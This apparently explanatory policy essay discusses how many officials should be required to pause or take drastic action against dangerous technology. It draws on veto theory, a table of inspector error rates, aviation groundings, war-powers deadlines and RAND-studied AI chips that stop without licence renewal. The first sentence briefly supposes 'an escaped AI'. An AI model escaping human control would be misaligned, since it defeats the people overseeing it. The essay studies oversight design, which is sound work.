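A body that needs several approvals may be too slow to stop an outbreak or an escaped AI. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given the pace of AI. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. A law can require one number of people to agree to halt something and a different number to agree to take drastic action against it.

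Sah and Stiglitz's work on vetoes suggests how to choose the numbers. Suppose that each of five inspectors has a 70% chance of recognising a real danger and a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who must agree | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false alarm each year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one inspector | 0.2% | 23% |
| Three of the five | 16% | 0.1% |

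If a mistaken pause delays a company by two weeks, it makes sense to let any one inspector order it. Three inspectors should have to agree before anyone destroys a laboratory's stocks or bombs a data centre. To stop one very cautious inspector from blocking a project for ever, the pause could expire after two weeks unless a majority extended it.

Aviation has something like this arrangement, because each country can close its own airspace to a plane. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union a day later and the United States a day after that. Other countries did not have to wait for the American regulator, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. An AI model that runs in another country's data centres is harder to keep out, so separate national powers to halt it would give less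 protection.

Halting can also be dangerous. Stopping a vaccine factory during an outbreak could kill people, so in that case it would be better to let any one of several officials start production and require a majority to stop it. Pausing the most careful AI company may help a careless one overtake it, unless the order covers both.

Some actions cannot wait for a majority vote, so a legislature can let an official act first and make the power expire within days unless legislators vote to extend it. British law does this with Treasury orders to the Bank of England. Leaders may still find a way around the deadline. The US War Powers Resolution generally gives presidents 60 days to fight without approval from Congress. In 2011 Barack Obama continued American operations in Libya beyond that limit, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities".

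Technical limits could be harder for a ruler to ignore. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have studied AI chips that would stop working unless somebody renewed their licence. If several independent parties had to approve each renewal, a ruler could not simply keep using the chips past the deadline. But whoever gained control of enough of those parties could switch off other people's AI and keep their own running.
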